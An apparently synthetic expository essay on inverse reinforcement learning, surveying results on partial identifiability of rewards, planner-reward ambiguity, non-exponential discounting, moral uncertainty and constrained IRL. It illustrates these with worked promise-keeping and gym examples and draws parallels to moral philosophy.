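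Small changes have small effects if we limit the size of the rewards. Suppose we infer from the woman's slips that keeping a promise is better than breaking it by a margin of 5, and every reward is between −20 and 20. A kept promise is then worth between −38 and 38 in total, whether trust follows or not, because the second step counts for 0.9 of its reward. If the chance of trust falls from 100% to 99%, the value of keeping changes by at most 0.01 × 76 = 0.76, so keeping is still better. If the chance falls to 30%, the value could change by up to 53.2, which is more than the margin, so this limit can't tell us whether keeping is still better.

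The limit of 20 must come from a source other than her choices. An observer who assumes that she never makes mistakes doesn't know her margin either. If the margin were 0.1 instead of 5, the change of 0.76 could reverse the best choice.

Skalse and Abate call their analysis worst-case and sketch how to make it probabilistic. Suppose the true reward very probably belongs to some set, such as the simple rewards, and the algorithm returns a member of that set whenever one fits the data. Any guarantee that holds within the set then holds with the same high probability. This would exclude the case of the woman with the −1,000, but it would not settle whether she cares about trust or about keeping her word, because both are simple and ordinary motives.

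### Learning enough without learning everything

Observing a person in two environments is often enough to infer a reward that can be applied in a third, even if her exact reward remains unknown. Rolland and colleagues give a condition on the three environments under which any reward that fits her behavior in the first two yields a policy that is optimal for her true reward in the third.

The underlying reasoning starts from the equations for identifying rewards from several environments. For an agent with an entropy bonus, two rewards that fit both records differ by some $F$ that counts as shaping in each environment:

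$$F(s,a)=\gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[\Phi_1(S')]-\Phi_1(s)=\gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[\Phi_2(S')]-\Phi_2(s).$$

The potentials $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ can differ. $F$ is harmless in a third environment if a third potential produces it there too. If this holds for every $F$ that satisfies the equations above, the remaining ambiguity can't affect the new policy.

Suppose the observer has watched the woman with the outcome reward at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3. The observer then knows that trust is worth 10 more to her than distrust, and that keeping a promise gives her 4 less than breaking it at the time of the act. The observer can therefore predict that at a discount factor of 0.6 her log-odds of keeping will be −4 + 0.6 × 10 = 2, so she will keep about 88% of her promises.

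The observer still doesn't know whether she enjoys being trusted (10 for leaving "trust kept") or dreads being distrusted (−10 for leaving "trust lost"). The difference matters if the friend cuts off all contact with people who let him down, because breaking a promise then ends the interaction at once and she never has to live with his distrust. Breaking the promise is worth 4 either way. Keeping it is worth 9 if she enjoys trust, so she should keep it, but 0 if she only dreads distrust, so she should break it.

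Comparative judgments can also help by distinguishing the woman who gets a reward of 9 for any kept promise from the one who gets 11.25 only if trust follows. The two choose alike when trust follows four times in five, because keeping a promise is then worth 9 to both. If the chance of trust falls to 30%, keeping is still worth 9 to the first but only 3.375 to the second, who should now break her promise.

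Preferences over lotteries determine a reward function up to potential shaping and scale, provided that the lotteries include trajectories that are currently impossible. Someone who knew all those preferences could therefore find the best policy under any transition function, as long as the discount factor stayed the same.

### Averaging over the fitting rewards

Often the observer has no second environment and nobody to ask. Many algorithms then pick an arbitrary reward that fits the observed behavior and act on it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead choose the policy with the smallest average loss over all the rewards that fit.

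Suppose the observer weights the outcome reward by $w$ and the act reward by $1-w$. When trust follows 30% of the time, keeping has an average value of $2.7w+9(1-w)$, which exceeds 4 when $w$ is below about 0.79. With equal weights, the average is 5.85, so the program should keep the promise. The same method works for any number of rewards because a policy's total is linear in the reward. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the best policy for the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid.

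The weights are harder to choose when there are infinitely many rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that even treating all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours some policies before there is any evidence. Suppose "trust kept" offers two ways of enjoying the friendship, while "trust lost" offers only one thing to do. The better of two random rewards tends to be higher than a single random reward, so keeping the promise is best under about 61% of these rewards.

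Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the values of states and the gaps between actions, instead of the rewards themselves. Their limits give equal weight to every deterministic policy when the agent acts optimally, with a similar result for noisy agents. The centroid then has a simple formula, which for a maximum-causal-entropy agent that can reach every state is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, up to scale. All the other terms in the formula of Cao and colleagues average to zero, because they depend on freely chosen state values that range evenly over positive and negative numbers.

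This is the myopic reward, which favours keeping the promise by 5 in every environment because it gives nothing for what follows. Averaging over everything she might value therefore leads to the same policy as the act reward. If she actually cares about trust and the program keeps the promise, she loses 1.3 when trust follows 30% of the time, and 1 when the discount factor is 0.3. Lazzati and Metelli's method treats policies evenly, but in new situations it favours the policy that suits people who care about the act.

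If the demonstrator chooses perfectly, the centroid gives 1 to each action she took and 0 to the alternatives, in every state she visited. Lazzati and Metelli tested it in simulations on a 10 by 10 grid, where the new environment reversed the arrow keys, so that pressing left moved the agent right. The resulting policies were similar to policies designed to match the demonstrator's mix of states and actions as closely as possible. Such policies make sense if she liked pressing those keys, but if she pressed them to get somewhere, she would now press the opposite ones.

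### Guarding against the worst fitting reward

A more cautious approach is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop this approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* for many uses of a reward, including planning in a new environment.

Suppose again that the outcome reward and the act reward are the only candidates and trust follows 30% of the time. A program that always keeps the promise loses 1.3 if the woman cares about trust, and one that always breaks it loses 5 if she cares about her word. A program that keeps it 79% of the time has the smallest worst-case loss, about 1.03 on average under either reward. Randomizing may be a good way to limit the loss, but it is a strange way to decide whether to keep someone's promise.

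If every reward that fits is a candidate, no policy has a finite worst-case loss, because some of these rewards make the loss from any mistake arbitrarily large. The cautious approach therefore needs a limit on the size of rewards. In their work on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli object that it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces. They add that the approach can be too conservative and that the cautious policy is generally hard to compute.

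Their algorithm for the cautious approach, Rob-ReL, has the easier task of estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. In their experiment, a simulated person called Alice travels along a three-lane road and gets a reward of 0.7 for passing a ball, 0.1 for a square and 0.2 for a triangle. The algorithm isn't given these numbers. It gets six pieces of feedback from her, some demonstrations and some comparisons, and uses them to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left.

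The true answer is 0.39, but the rewards that fit the feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an algorithm that picked an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by about 1.64. The midpoint halves the worst possible error but adds no information about Alice. Since the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't determine which way of steering she prefers.

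Lazzati and Metelli define the uninformativeness of evidence for a given purpose as the largest possible error of the best estimate. With the same two candidates as before, suppose the observer wants to estimate the margin by which the woman prefers keeping to breaking. In the original world the margin is 5 under both candidates, so her record has an uninformativeness of zero. When trust follows 30% of the time, the margin is −1.3 under one and 5 under the other. The best estimate is then 1.85, which is off by 3.15 under either, so the uninformativeness is 3.15. If that is too large, the observer has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

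### Familiar verdicts and unfamiliar cases

None of these papers discusses moral principles, but people who agree about familiar moral cases can also disagree about new ones. Suppose two sisters have agreed about every promise they ever discussed. One thinks promises matter only because breaking them destroys trust, and the other thinks they are binding whatever the consequences. Their mother, to whom they promised never to sell the family house, develops dementia and forgets the promise. The sister who cares about trust now sees no reason to keep it, while the other thinks they are still bound by it, a disagreement they could not have predicted from their past agreement.

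A change in how much the future matters can divide people in a similar way. One person may condemn dumping chemical waste because it is reckless, and another because of the harm it will do in a century. If both become convinced that harms so far away count for very little, only the first will still have a reason to condemn the dumping.

The worst-case theorems have a moral counterpart. For any record of verdicts, we can invent a theory that matches all of them and gives the opposite verdict in every new case. Most people would dismiss such a theory, as they would dismiss the idea that the woman secretly loses 1,000 if she keeps a promise and nobody notices. But dismissing absurd theories doesn't help us choose between the sisters' views, since both are ordinary.

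A judge could follow precedent in a new case by treating the act as people treated the most similar earlier one. Her method would resemble the centroid, which extends approval of an act to new circumstances regardless of the act's purpose. In the mother's case, the centroid favours keeping the promise, although the sisters' record doesn't support one of their reasons over the other.

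## When the chooser errs or is unsure

Every method so far, including averaging over the fitting rewards, assumes a model of how the woman chooses. Either she always picks a best action, or she makes mistakes according to a known formula. An observer who doesn't know the model has to infer from the same behaviour both what she values and how well she pursues it.

### Values and planners

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a person's values into conduct a planner. Formally it is a behavioural model, except that it is now one of the unknowns. It contains all of her good sense, biases and weaknesses. The observer sees only the policy that the planner and the reward produce together, and many pairs produce the same one. Here are four that fit a woman who always keeps her promise:

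| How she chooses | What she values | What a program should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | The outcome reward | Keep the promise |
| Picks the worst action | The negative of the outcome reward | Break it |
| Keeps promises whatever she values | Nothing | Either |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Keep the promise |

For the woman in the second row, being trusted is worth −10 and a free afternoon −4. Keeping her promise is worth −9 and breaking it −4, and she always picks the worse option. In the third row, any reward could replace "nothing". The same construction is the whole proof of Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem, that every reward function fits every policy. It pairs the reward with a planner that ignores it and outputs the policy.

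The usual remedies don't resolve this ambiguity. Watching someone in more environments can reduce the ambiguity that reward shaping causes, but a person who minimises the negative of a reward acts exactly like a person who maximises the reward, in every environment. For example, the women in the first two rows would both break the promise if it were secret. Asking people to compare histories fails too, because a judge with the opposite values who gets every comparison backwards gives the same answers. Hosseini and colleagues use several judges and let the majority decide who got the comparisons backwards, but this assumes that the majority did not.

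A program that has to act under this ambiguity can't rule out a large loss either. Mindermann and Armstrong adapt a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the program follows, its loss under some reward is at least half of the largest loss any policy could have under any reward. The reward with the widest gap between its best and worst policies shows why. The value of the program's policy lies somewhere in that gap. Its distance from the top is the program's loss under this reward, and its distance from the bottom is the loss under the negative of this reward. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so one of them is at least half of it. If the outcome reward and its negative are the only candidates, a program that tosses a coin to decide whether to keep the promise loses 2.5 on average under either, which is half the margin of 5, and any other plan loses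 more under one of them.

Mindermann and Armstrong see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without extra assumptions. The chooser's behavior is the "is", and her reward function, which a helper ought to pursue on her behalf, is the "ought".

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, though it usually solves problems like it. For example, countless laws fit any finite set of measurements, and scientists get by because they don't take the convoluted ones seriously.

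One measure of the complexity of a planner and reward is the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both. Running the planner on the reward produces the conduct and takes hardly any extra code, so no pair that fits the conduct can be much shorter than the shortest description of it. Some absurd pairs are hardly any longer than that description. One has a planner that produces the observed conduct whatever the reward, and another has a reward of 1 for that conduct and 0 for anything else. Each adds only a line or two to the description, so both are among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing the reward while keeping the conduct the same takes two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward, so a person's values and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

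Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the pair we would recognise as correct is much longer, because it has to include the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a correct pair would have to include its size for each good in this particular person.

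Her conduct doesn't provide those figures, because people who see the same conduct disagree about how much of it was a mistake. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The Allais paradox is a set of choices between gambles in which many people depart from standard decision theory. In a study of it, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of the questions also affects what people say about their own values.

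Mindermann and Armstrong present this part of the argument as a conjecture. They have no formal definition of a reasonable pair, and remark that a definition would probably solve the whole problem. Program length depends on the programming language, and a sufficiently contrived language could encode the correct pair as the single symbol 0. They therefore restrict their claims to languages in which basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, are short.

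The result about opposites needs only that restriction, so it holds even if the conjecture is false. Pairs that are "about equally simple" can still differ greatly in probability: if each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But which pair is longer depends on the language used to describe them, and the shorter one isn't necessarily right.

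The theorems cover only what an observer can learn from behavior. Someone who could examine the woman's brain would have more evidence, and might find nothing resembling a mechanism for picking the worst option. But they would still have to decide which brain signals counted as her values and which as cravings or habits.

People constantly guess at each other's values and mistakes, and their guesses often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they specify which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Some are hardly controversial. Assuming that people get what they want more often than its opposite rules out the woman in the second row, and assuming that what people value makes some difference to what they do rules out the woman in the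 third.

Mild assumptions like these don't settle whether a smoker who keeps failing to quit values smoking or is addicted to it. Economists who infer preferences directly from choices make a much stronger assumption, but Mindermann and Armstrong object that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. Gormann and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. For example, a program that treated the smoker's relapses as preferences would keep him supplied with cigarettes.

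### Wrong models that do no harm

Skalse and Abate give conditions under which an observer whose model is slightly wrong can still learn enough about the reward. Let $f$ be the model the observer assumes and $g$ the process that produces the choices. If the true reward is $R^*$, the observer sees $g(R^*)$ and infers a reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H)=g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate require that $R_H$ always be equivalent to $R^*$ for the purpose at hand, for example because both have the same best policies. They also require that $f$ could produce any choices that $g$ might produce, and that the observer would infer an equivalent reward if $f$ were correct.

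Given that last requirement, Skalse and Abate prove that the model tolerates exactly the mistakes of the form

$$g(R)=f(t(R)),$$

where $t$ changes each reward into an equivalent one. The real process has to look like the assumed one acting on a harmlessly altered reward. If it does, the observer recovers something equivalent to the altered reward, and so to the true one. Conversely, if the model tolerates the mistake, then for every reward $R$ the observer's answer is some equivalent reward $R'$ with $f(R')=g(R)$, and replacing $R$ by $R'$ is the harmless change.

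If the purpose is to rank all policies, the harmless changes to the reward are shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Of these, only multiplication affects choices in the Boltzmann model, and it has the same effect as a different precision. An observer using this model can therefore assume the wrong precision, even if the error varies with what the person values, and still rank the policies correctly. Any other mistake in the model can lead to a wrong ranking. For example, an observer who assumes a precision of 1 when the woman's is 0.5 infers a margin of 2.5 instead of 5, but ranks every policy correctly.

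An observer who only wants to find the best policies can use the Boltzmann model even when the chooser departs much further from it. The slips can follow any pattern as long as every action has some chance of being chosen and the best actions are exactly the most likely ones. A woman who keeps 60% of her promises, however much is at stake, doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula, but the observer still correctly concludes that she prefers keeping them. The inference fails for people who usually act against their values, such as a man who wants to ring his mother every Sunday but mostly doesn't.

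If the model is a perfect chooser who takes each best action some of the time, no error in the assumed process is tolerable, even for this purpose. The model predicts identical records for rewards with the same best policies, so $f(t(R))$ always equals $f(R)$, and the only process of the required form is the assumed one.

Mistakes about the discount factor (how patient the agent is) or the transition function (how the world works) are especially dangerous. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in either can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This happens because rewards that fit equally well under the wrong discount factor or transition function can have opposite optimal policies under the right one, which is also why transfer is unsafe.

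That is a worst case, but bigger mistakes do damage with ordinary values too. Suppose the woman has the outcome reward and a precision of 1, and her friend notices only 30% of kept promises. Keeping a promise is worth 2.7 to her and breaking it is worth 4, so she keeps about 21% of her promises. An observer who knows that breaking is worth 4, and believes that keeping a promise always earns trust, concludes that trust is worth 3 to her instead of 10. When she later makes a promise to a friend who notices everything, a program that uses this reward will break it.

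In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan and colleagues tried many models from behavioural psychology. They found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that making the model less wrong reduces the error.

The inference depends on how the woman believes the world works, and the observer can't see her beliefs either. In the post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a poker player calls her opponent's bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may be in love with her opponent and expect to lose. Watching her play against strangers would probably show which is true. But a belief that a person holds in every situation, such as that broken promises always come to light, can look like a value in any situation the observer arranges.

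### Impatience that changes its mind

Almost all of these results assume that an agent discounts each further step by the same factor. Behavioural scientists have extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$. The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership.

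Buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits are worth 30. With $k=1$, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it seems worth doing. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so her preference has reversed although nothing about the gym has changed. Only discounting with a constant discount factor never produces such reversals.

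So "choosing the best action" no longer has a single meaning. Skalse and Abate distinguish three agents:

| Agent | What she does about her changing preferences | At the gym |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Sticks to the plan that was best at the start | Buys and exercises |
| Naive | Makes a new plan at every step and expects to follow it | Buys, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | Foresees what she will do later and plans around it | Doesn't buy |

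An observer who assumes a constant discount factor misreads both the naive and the sophisticated agent. The naive agent buys a gym membership and never uses it. The observer must either treat this as a mistake or infer that she likes owning a gym card, in which case a program trying to help her would buy her more of them. The sophisticated agent never buys a membership. If the observer knows the costs and assumes a discount factor of 0.9, then the benefits $B$ must satisfy −1 − 0.9 × 16 + 0.81$B$ ≤ 0. The observer would conclude that the benefits are worth at most about 19 to her, when they are worth 30.

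Suppose instead that the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts and whether she is resolute, naive or sophisticated. Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to each kind of agent's choices and show that the choices of naive and sophisticated agents determine the reward up to a version of potential shaping. As before, all the Q-values in a state can shift by the same amount, but the matching rewards have no simple formula and must be computed backwards from the end of the episode. The results cover only environments where episodes are certain to end, and Skalse and Abate leave open the exact ambiguity for resolute agents.

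The remaining ambiguity matters if we want to help a person get what she values without copying her impatience. With $k=1$, the next step has a weight of one half, so for a woman with the outcome reward, keeping the promise is worth 5 and breaking it is worth 4. A second woman gets 15 for the act of keeping and loses 20 at the next step, when she has to live with being trusted. Keeping is also worth 15 − 10 = 5 to her, so the two behave identically. If a program plans for them with a steady discount factor of 0.9, keeping is worth 9 to the first woman and −3 to the second.

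Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment that ends, every reward has a rival like this unless the steady discount factor happens to equal the weight the agent gives to the next step. Even when they are equal, some longer environment separates steady discounting from hers, unless hers was steady all along. Treating her impatience as a mistake to correct, or as part of what she values, is itself a normative assumption.

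### Learning from people who all fall short

A method can limit the size of a chooser's mistakes without modelling them in detail. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that somebody has declared, for each demonstrator, a limit on how far that person's conduct can fall short of the best possible. The algorithm keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their declared limit.

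Suppose two friends each face equal numbers of promises and debts. Anna always keeps her promises but tosses a coin to decide whether to repay a debt. Ben always repays but tosses a coin to decide whether to keep a promise. On average, each loses at most 1 per decision compared with the best choice. Anna repays a debt in only a quarter of her decisions, so from her record alone, defaulting could be better than repaying by as much as 4. Ben repays a debt in half of his decisions, so his record lowers that limit to 2. Anna's record likewise halves the limit on how much better breaking a promise could be than keeping it. A method that learns from a ranking of demonstrators could learn nothing here, since neither friend is better than the other.

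Kim and colleagues prove that the surviving set never grows as demonstrators are added, and they bound how badly its members can misjudge perfect conduct. One bound is small when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to perfect conduct and has small declared losses. Another applies even if nobody comes close, provided that the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough and the declared losses are nearly exact. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two standard methods, a maximum-entropy method with a separate precision for each person and a ranking method, stay wrong by a fixed amount while the first bound shrinks towards zero.

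Kim and colleagues' method still needs assumptions about rationality. A reward that gives every step the same value fits every declaration, because nobody can fall short if nothing matters, so the method needs further rules for picking a useful reward. The guarantees also fail if someone loses more than was declared, because the algorithm may then discard the true reward. Declaring that Ben loses at most 1 requires already knowing a good deal about how much promises matter.

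### Unsure, not mistaken

People can also be uncertain about what they value without making any mistake. AI safety researchers have discussed the case of two rational people, Alice and Bob. Alice doesn't know which of several value systems is right, so she acts on an average of them, weighted by her confidence in each. Bob is certain that he values all the same things, with weights that happen to equal Alice's probabilities.

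Suppose Alice and Bob have each promised a dying man to tend his grave, and an afternoon off is worth 4 to each of them. Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that promises to the dead matter, in which case tending the grave is worth 10, and a 40% chance that it is worth nothing, so its expected worth to her is 6. Bob is certain that it is worth 6. Both choose to tend the grave, and they would mistakenly take the afternoon off at the same rate. But if a philosopher convinces Alice that the dead have no claims on us, she will take the afternoon off, while Bob will still tend the grave. A program meant to help Bob should tend the grave, while one meant to help Alice should also look for arguments about whether promises to the dead matter.

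Several people replied that Alice and Bob don't act alike, because Alice will look for information about her values. Knowing the answer in advance would raise her expected value from 6 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, so she should give up as much as 1.6 to find out, while Bob should give up nothing. One critic concluded that an Alice who behaves like Bob isn't rational, since she ought to be reading philosophy. The response was that the case is meant for situations in which she has no way of learning more, so wanting the answer makes no difference to what she does.

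Another reply was that the program can learn how Alice would respond to moral arguments from almost any evidence about how she thinks, even from watching her eat breakfast. This seems right in principle, but the program then has to model her as a physical system as well as a chooser, and it needs good prior assumptions to infer her moral responses from such evidence. Another reader warned that a machine might not be able to learn these assumptions from data, since people owe many of theirs to the structure of their brains. The case's author found the idea of modelling Alice as a physical system confusing, but did not claim that it was wrong.

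A more practical suggestion was to talk to Alice. The program can act on her weighted average for now, pass on any relevant argument it finds, and see what she does. The person who proposed this thought the harder problem was the realistic case where Alice handles her uncertainty badly. She might act only on the theory she finds most likely, and the observer would again face an unknown planner.

Whether Alice's doubt differs from Bob's mixture depends on whether anything could resolve it. The LessWrong entry *moral uncertainty* gives the example of an agent for whom eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy and €10 if he didn't. This agent therefore has a reason to study history. The entry adds that uncertainty about values works as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. If no argument or experience could move Alice, her difference from Bob would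 never show in what either of them did. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has a chapter on moral information, which presupposes that people can sometimes get it.

### Verdicts that may be mistaken

A person's judgment that an act is wrong depends on what makes acts wrong and on how well she detects it, which plays the role of the planner. A philosopher sees only the judgment, so a defender of any principle can keep it despite any contrary verdict by calling the verdict a mistake.

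The promise to the dying man was supposed to separate the trust theory from the fidelity theory, because most people think that breaking it is wrong even though nobody would ever know. But a defender of the trust theory can say that most people are mistaken. She can explain that they learned to condemn broken promises where doing so protects trust, and that the habit persists where there is no trust to protect. The fidelity theorist needs a similar explanation for people who feel that a forgotten promise no longer binds them. Both theories then fit everybody's reactions, so the case no longer separates them. Baumann's sceptical argument concerned theories that agree on every verdict. Once people's verdicts can be wrong, theories that disagree about what to do can also fit the evidence equally well.

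The absurd pairs also have moral versions. In one, every confident verdict is exactly backwards. In another, people would have reached the same verdicts whatever the moral truth was. Some philosophers defend the second version, arguing that evolution gave people the moral reactions that helped their ancestors survive, whether or not those reactions were true.

The best-known response is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in 1971. A person starts with the verdicts she trusts most, looks for principles that fit them, and then revises verdicts and principles in turn until they support each other. This resembles choosing the reward and the planner together. Deciding which verdicts to trust at the start already requires a theory of error. Rawls favoured verdicts that people reach calmly, confidently and without a personal stake in the answer. Mindermann and Armstrong mention reflective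 equilibrium among the attempts to separate values from mistakes, and they consider all of these attempts underdefined and disputed. Two people who start with different verdicts, or who differ in how willing they are to give verdicts up, may each reach an equilibrium and still disagree.

Judging principles together with theories of error still limits which combinations are plausible, because a theory of error can make its own predictions. If people condemn secret betrayals only because they half expect them to be discovered, the condemnation should weaken as the secrecy becomes more convincing. If it doesn't, the trust theorist has to attribute it to some other error. A theory that needs a new error for every verdict that conflicts with it explains as little as a reward that restates the choices.

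Some errors are errors on every theory in the dispute. Hardly anyone thinks the order in which an interviewer describes two cases affects which act is wrong. A philosopher can therefore discount verdicts that change with the order without first deciding between the trust and fidelity theories. The trust theorist's claim about habit is different. Even if psychologists confirmed that the habit exists and explains the verdict, the fidelity theorist could reply that it is a good habit because it tracks what promises require.

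## Inferring rules and several values at once

The methods covered so far infer a single reward function, but few people would describe their morality that way. They mention things they would never do, and values such as honesty and kindness that can conflict. Some researchers therefore try to infer a person's prohibitions, or the weights she gives to several named values.

The usual way to model a prohibition is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent collects as much reward as she can while keeping some quantity, such as the share of promises she breaks, below a limit. Constrained inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward, the limits or both from her behavior. This is difficult because someone who refuses to do something may be following a rule or may just assign the act a very low reward.

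### A rule or a price

Suppose Ruth and Gwen can each break a promise to get a free afternoon, which each values at 4. Both choose noisily, with an entropy bonus of weight 1. Ruth follows a rule that she may break at most one promise in ten. Gwen has no rule, but she feels guilty when she breaks a promise. For simplicity, assume that neither gets anything else from keeping or breaking a promise.

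Let $p$ be the share of promises that Ruth breaks. Without her rule she would break 98.2% of them. With it, she maximises $4p+H(p)$ subject to $p\le 0.1$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of her choice. The standard tool for such problems, the Lagrange multiplier, replaces the limit with a price $\lambda$ on each broken promise, so that she maximises

$$4p+H(p)-\lambda(p-0.1).$$

At the best $p$ the slope is zero, so $4-\lambda+\log\frac{1-p}{p}=0$. Setting $p=0.1$ gives $\lambda=4+\log 9\approx 6.2$. If Gwen's guilt penalty has this value, she also breaks exactly one promise in ten, and no one could use a record of these promises to tell the two women apart.

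They come apart when the afternoon becomes more or less attractive.

| Value of the afternoon | Ruth breaks | Gwen breaks | Guilt that would match Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0 | 10% | 0.2% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 6.2 |
| 8 | 10% | 86% | 10.2 |

Gwen's guilt stays at 6.2 however much the afternoon is worth, but the penalty that imitates Ruth's rule is larger when the afternoon is worth more. In the first row, Ruth doesn't want the afternoon enough to reach her limit, so the rule has no effect.

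Ruth and Gwen also differ in how they treat some promises when others become more tempting to break. Suppose keeping half of their promises now means giving up an afternoon worth 8, while the other half are as before. Ruth's limit covers all her promises together, so most of the promises she breaks are now the tempting ones. She breaks about 19.5% of those and only 0.4% of the others, down from 10%. Gwen still breaks 10% of the others.

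Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the equivalence in general. If the agent gets a suitable bonus for randomness and the rules leave her some freedom, a constrained agent behaves exactly like an unconstrained one who incurs a fixed penalty for breaking each rule. Without the bonus, the match is weaker. For example, a perfect chooser whose guilt is exactly 4 is indifferent, so she might break one promise in ten or all of them.

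An absolute rule is harder for a noisy chooser to imitate, because she would occasionally do even an act with a very large penalty. In practice this hardly helps the observer, because with guilt of 14, Gwen would break promises too rarely for anyone to tell her from a woman with an absolute rule. Offering both of them an afternoon worth 20 would separate them, since Gwen would then break her promise 99.8% of the time. But no list of offers can prove that someone has an absolute rule, because guilt well above the largest offer would also explain every refusal.

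Moral philosophers disagree on the same point. Some think certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences, and others think a prohibition can be overridden when enough is at stake. They disagree about cases with enormous stakes, such as a lie that saves a city, and people's judgments about such cases are probably among their least reliable.

### What a rule hides

Ruth breaks one promise in ten whether the afternoon off is worth 0, 4 or 8 to her. An observer who knows her rule can therefore conclude only that the afternoon is worth at least −2.2, the value at which she would break one in ten without the rule. Since that range includes both negative and positive values, the observer can't tell whether she likes afternoons off.

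Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour characterise every reward that fits a constrained agent's conduct. With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$, the fitting rewards are

$$R(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S')]+\sum_i \xi_i\,c_i(s,a),\qquad \xi_i\ge 0.$$

The terms before the sum are Cao and colleagues' formula, with its free value $V(s)$ for each state. In the sum, $c_i(s,a)$ is the cost that counts toward rule $i$'s limit, and $\xi_i$ can be any non-negative number if the agent is at that limit and must be zero otherwise. The usual ambiguity from potential shaping therefore remains, and each binding rule adds another, because the agent may want what the rule restricts more than her conduct suggests, by any amount.

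An observer who ignores the rule gets a definite but wrong answer. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, an agent values option B at 2 more than option A but may choose B at most three-quarters of the time. The observer infers a difference of $\log 3\approx 1.1$. Without the rule, the observer would expect the agent to keep choosing B 75% of the time, but the agent would choose it 88% of the time.

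They also show that identifying the reward up to shaping depends on the entropy bonus, even without rules. With a bonus based on the squares of the probabilities, an agent can give a poor option zero probability. In their example, the agent always picks the option worth 2 over the one worth 0, and any lower reward for the rejected option would fit this behavior equally well.

Transfer is harder too. With an entropy bonus, an inferred reward gives the right conduct after any small change in the transition function and under any new limits if and only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. In an environment with more than one state, an observer can never identify the reward this precisely unless something restricts the candidate rewards.

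A list of features can supply the restriction if no combination of them matches shaping or the costs that the rules count. Ruth's case doesn't meet this condition. In her world a free afternoon always comes with a broken promise, so an observer can't separate the value she might place on free time from the cost that her rule counts. Watching how she spends her time when she has promised nothing would help. But if the observer's list includes "dislikes breaking promises", no number of such afternoons will be enough, because the dislike and the rule both concern broken promises. Her conduct under the rule then cannot show whether she would keep her promises without it.

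### Finding the rules

Ruth's observer at least knew her rule. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer the rules as well, from people who share them but want different things. Drivers, for example, obey the same speed limits, though one wants the shortest route and another the prettiest. The method, called MOCI, takes a pile of unlabelled routes and an assumed number of types of people, and repeats these steps:

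1. Estimate how likely each route is to have come from each type of person.
2. Adjust each type's weights on the features of the terrain so that the predicted routes match the ones assigned to that type.
3. Among the places that nobody visited, find the one whose removal from the map would make the recorded routes most probable, and mark it as forbidden. Continue until the improvement falls below a threshold.

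Removing a place also removes every route through it. The model then spreads its probability over fewer routes, so each recorded route gets a larger share. The increase is largest when the model had given a high probability to routes through the removed place but nobody took them.

Shah and colleagues tested this on a 6 by 6 grid of grass, rock, water and plain tiles, with ten routes from a simulated grass-lover and ten from a rock-lover. Neither could enter the water. MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some harmless tiles that neither had visited. On a 5 by 5 grid, its average squared error in identifying forbidden tiles was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume everyone wants the same thing.

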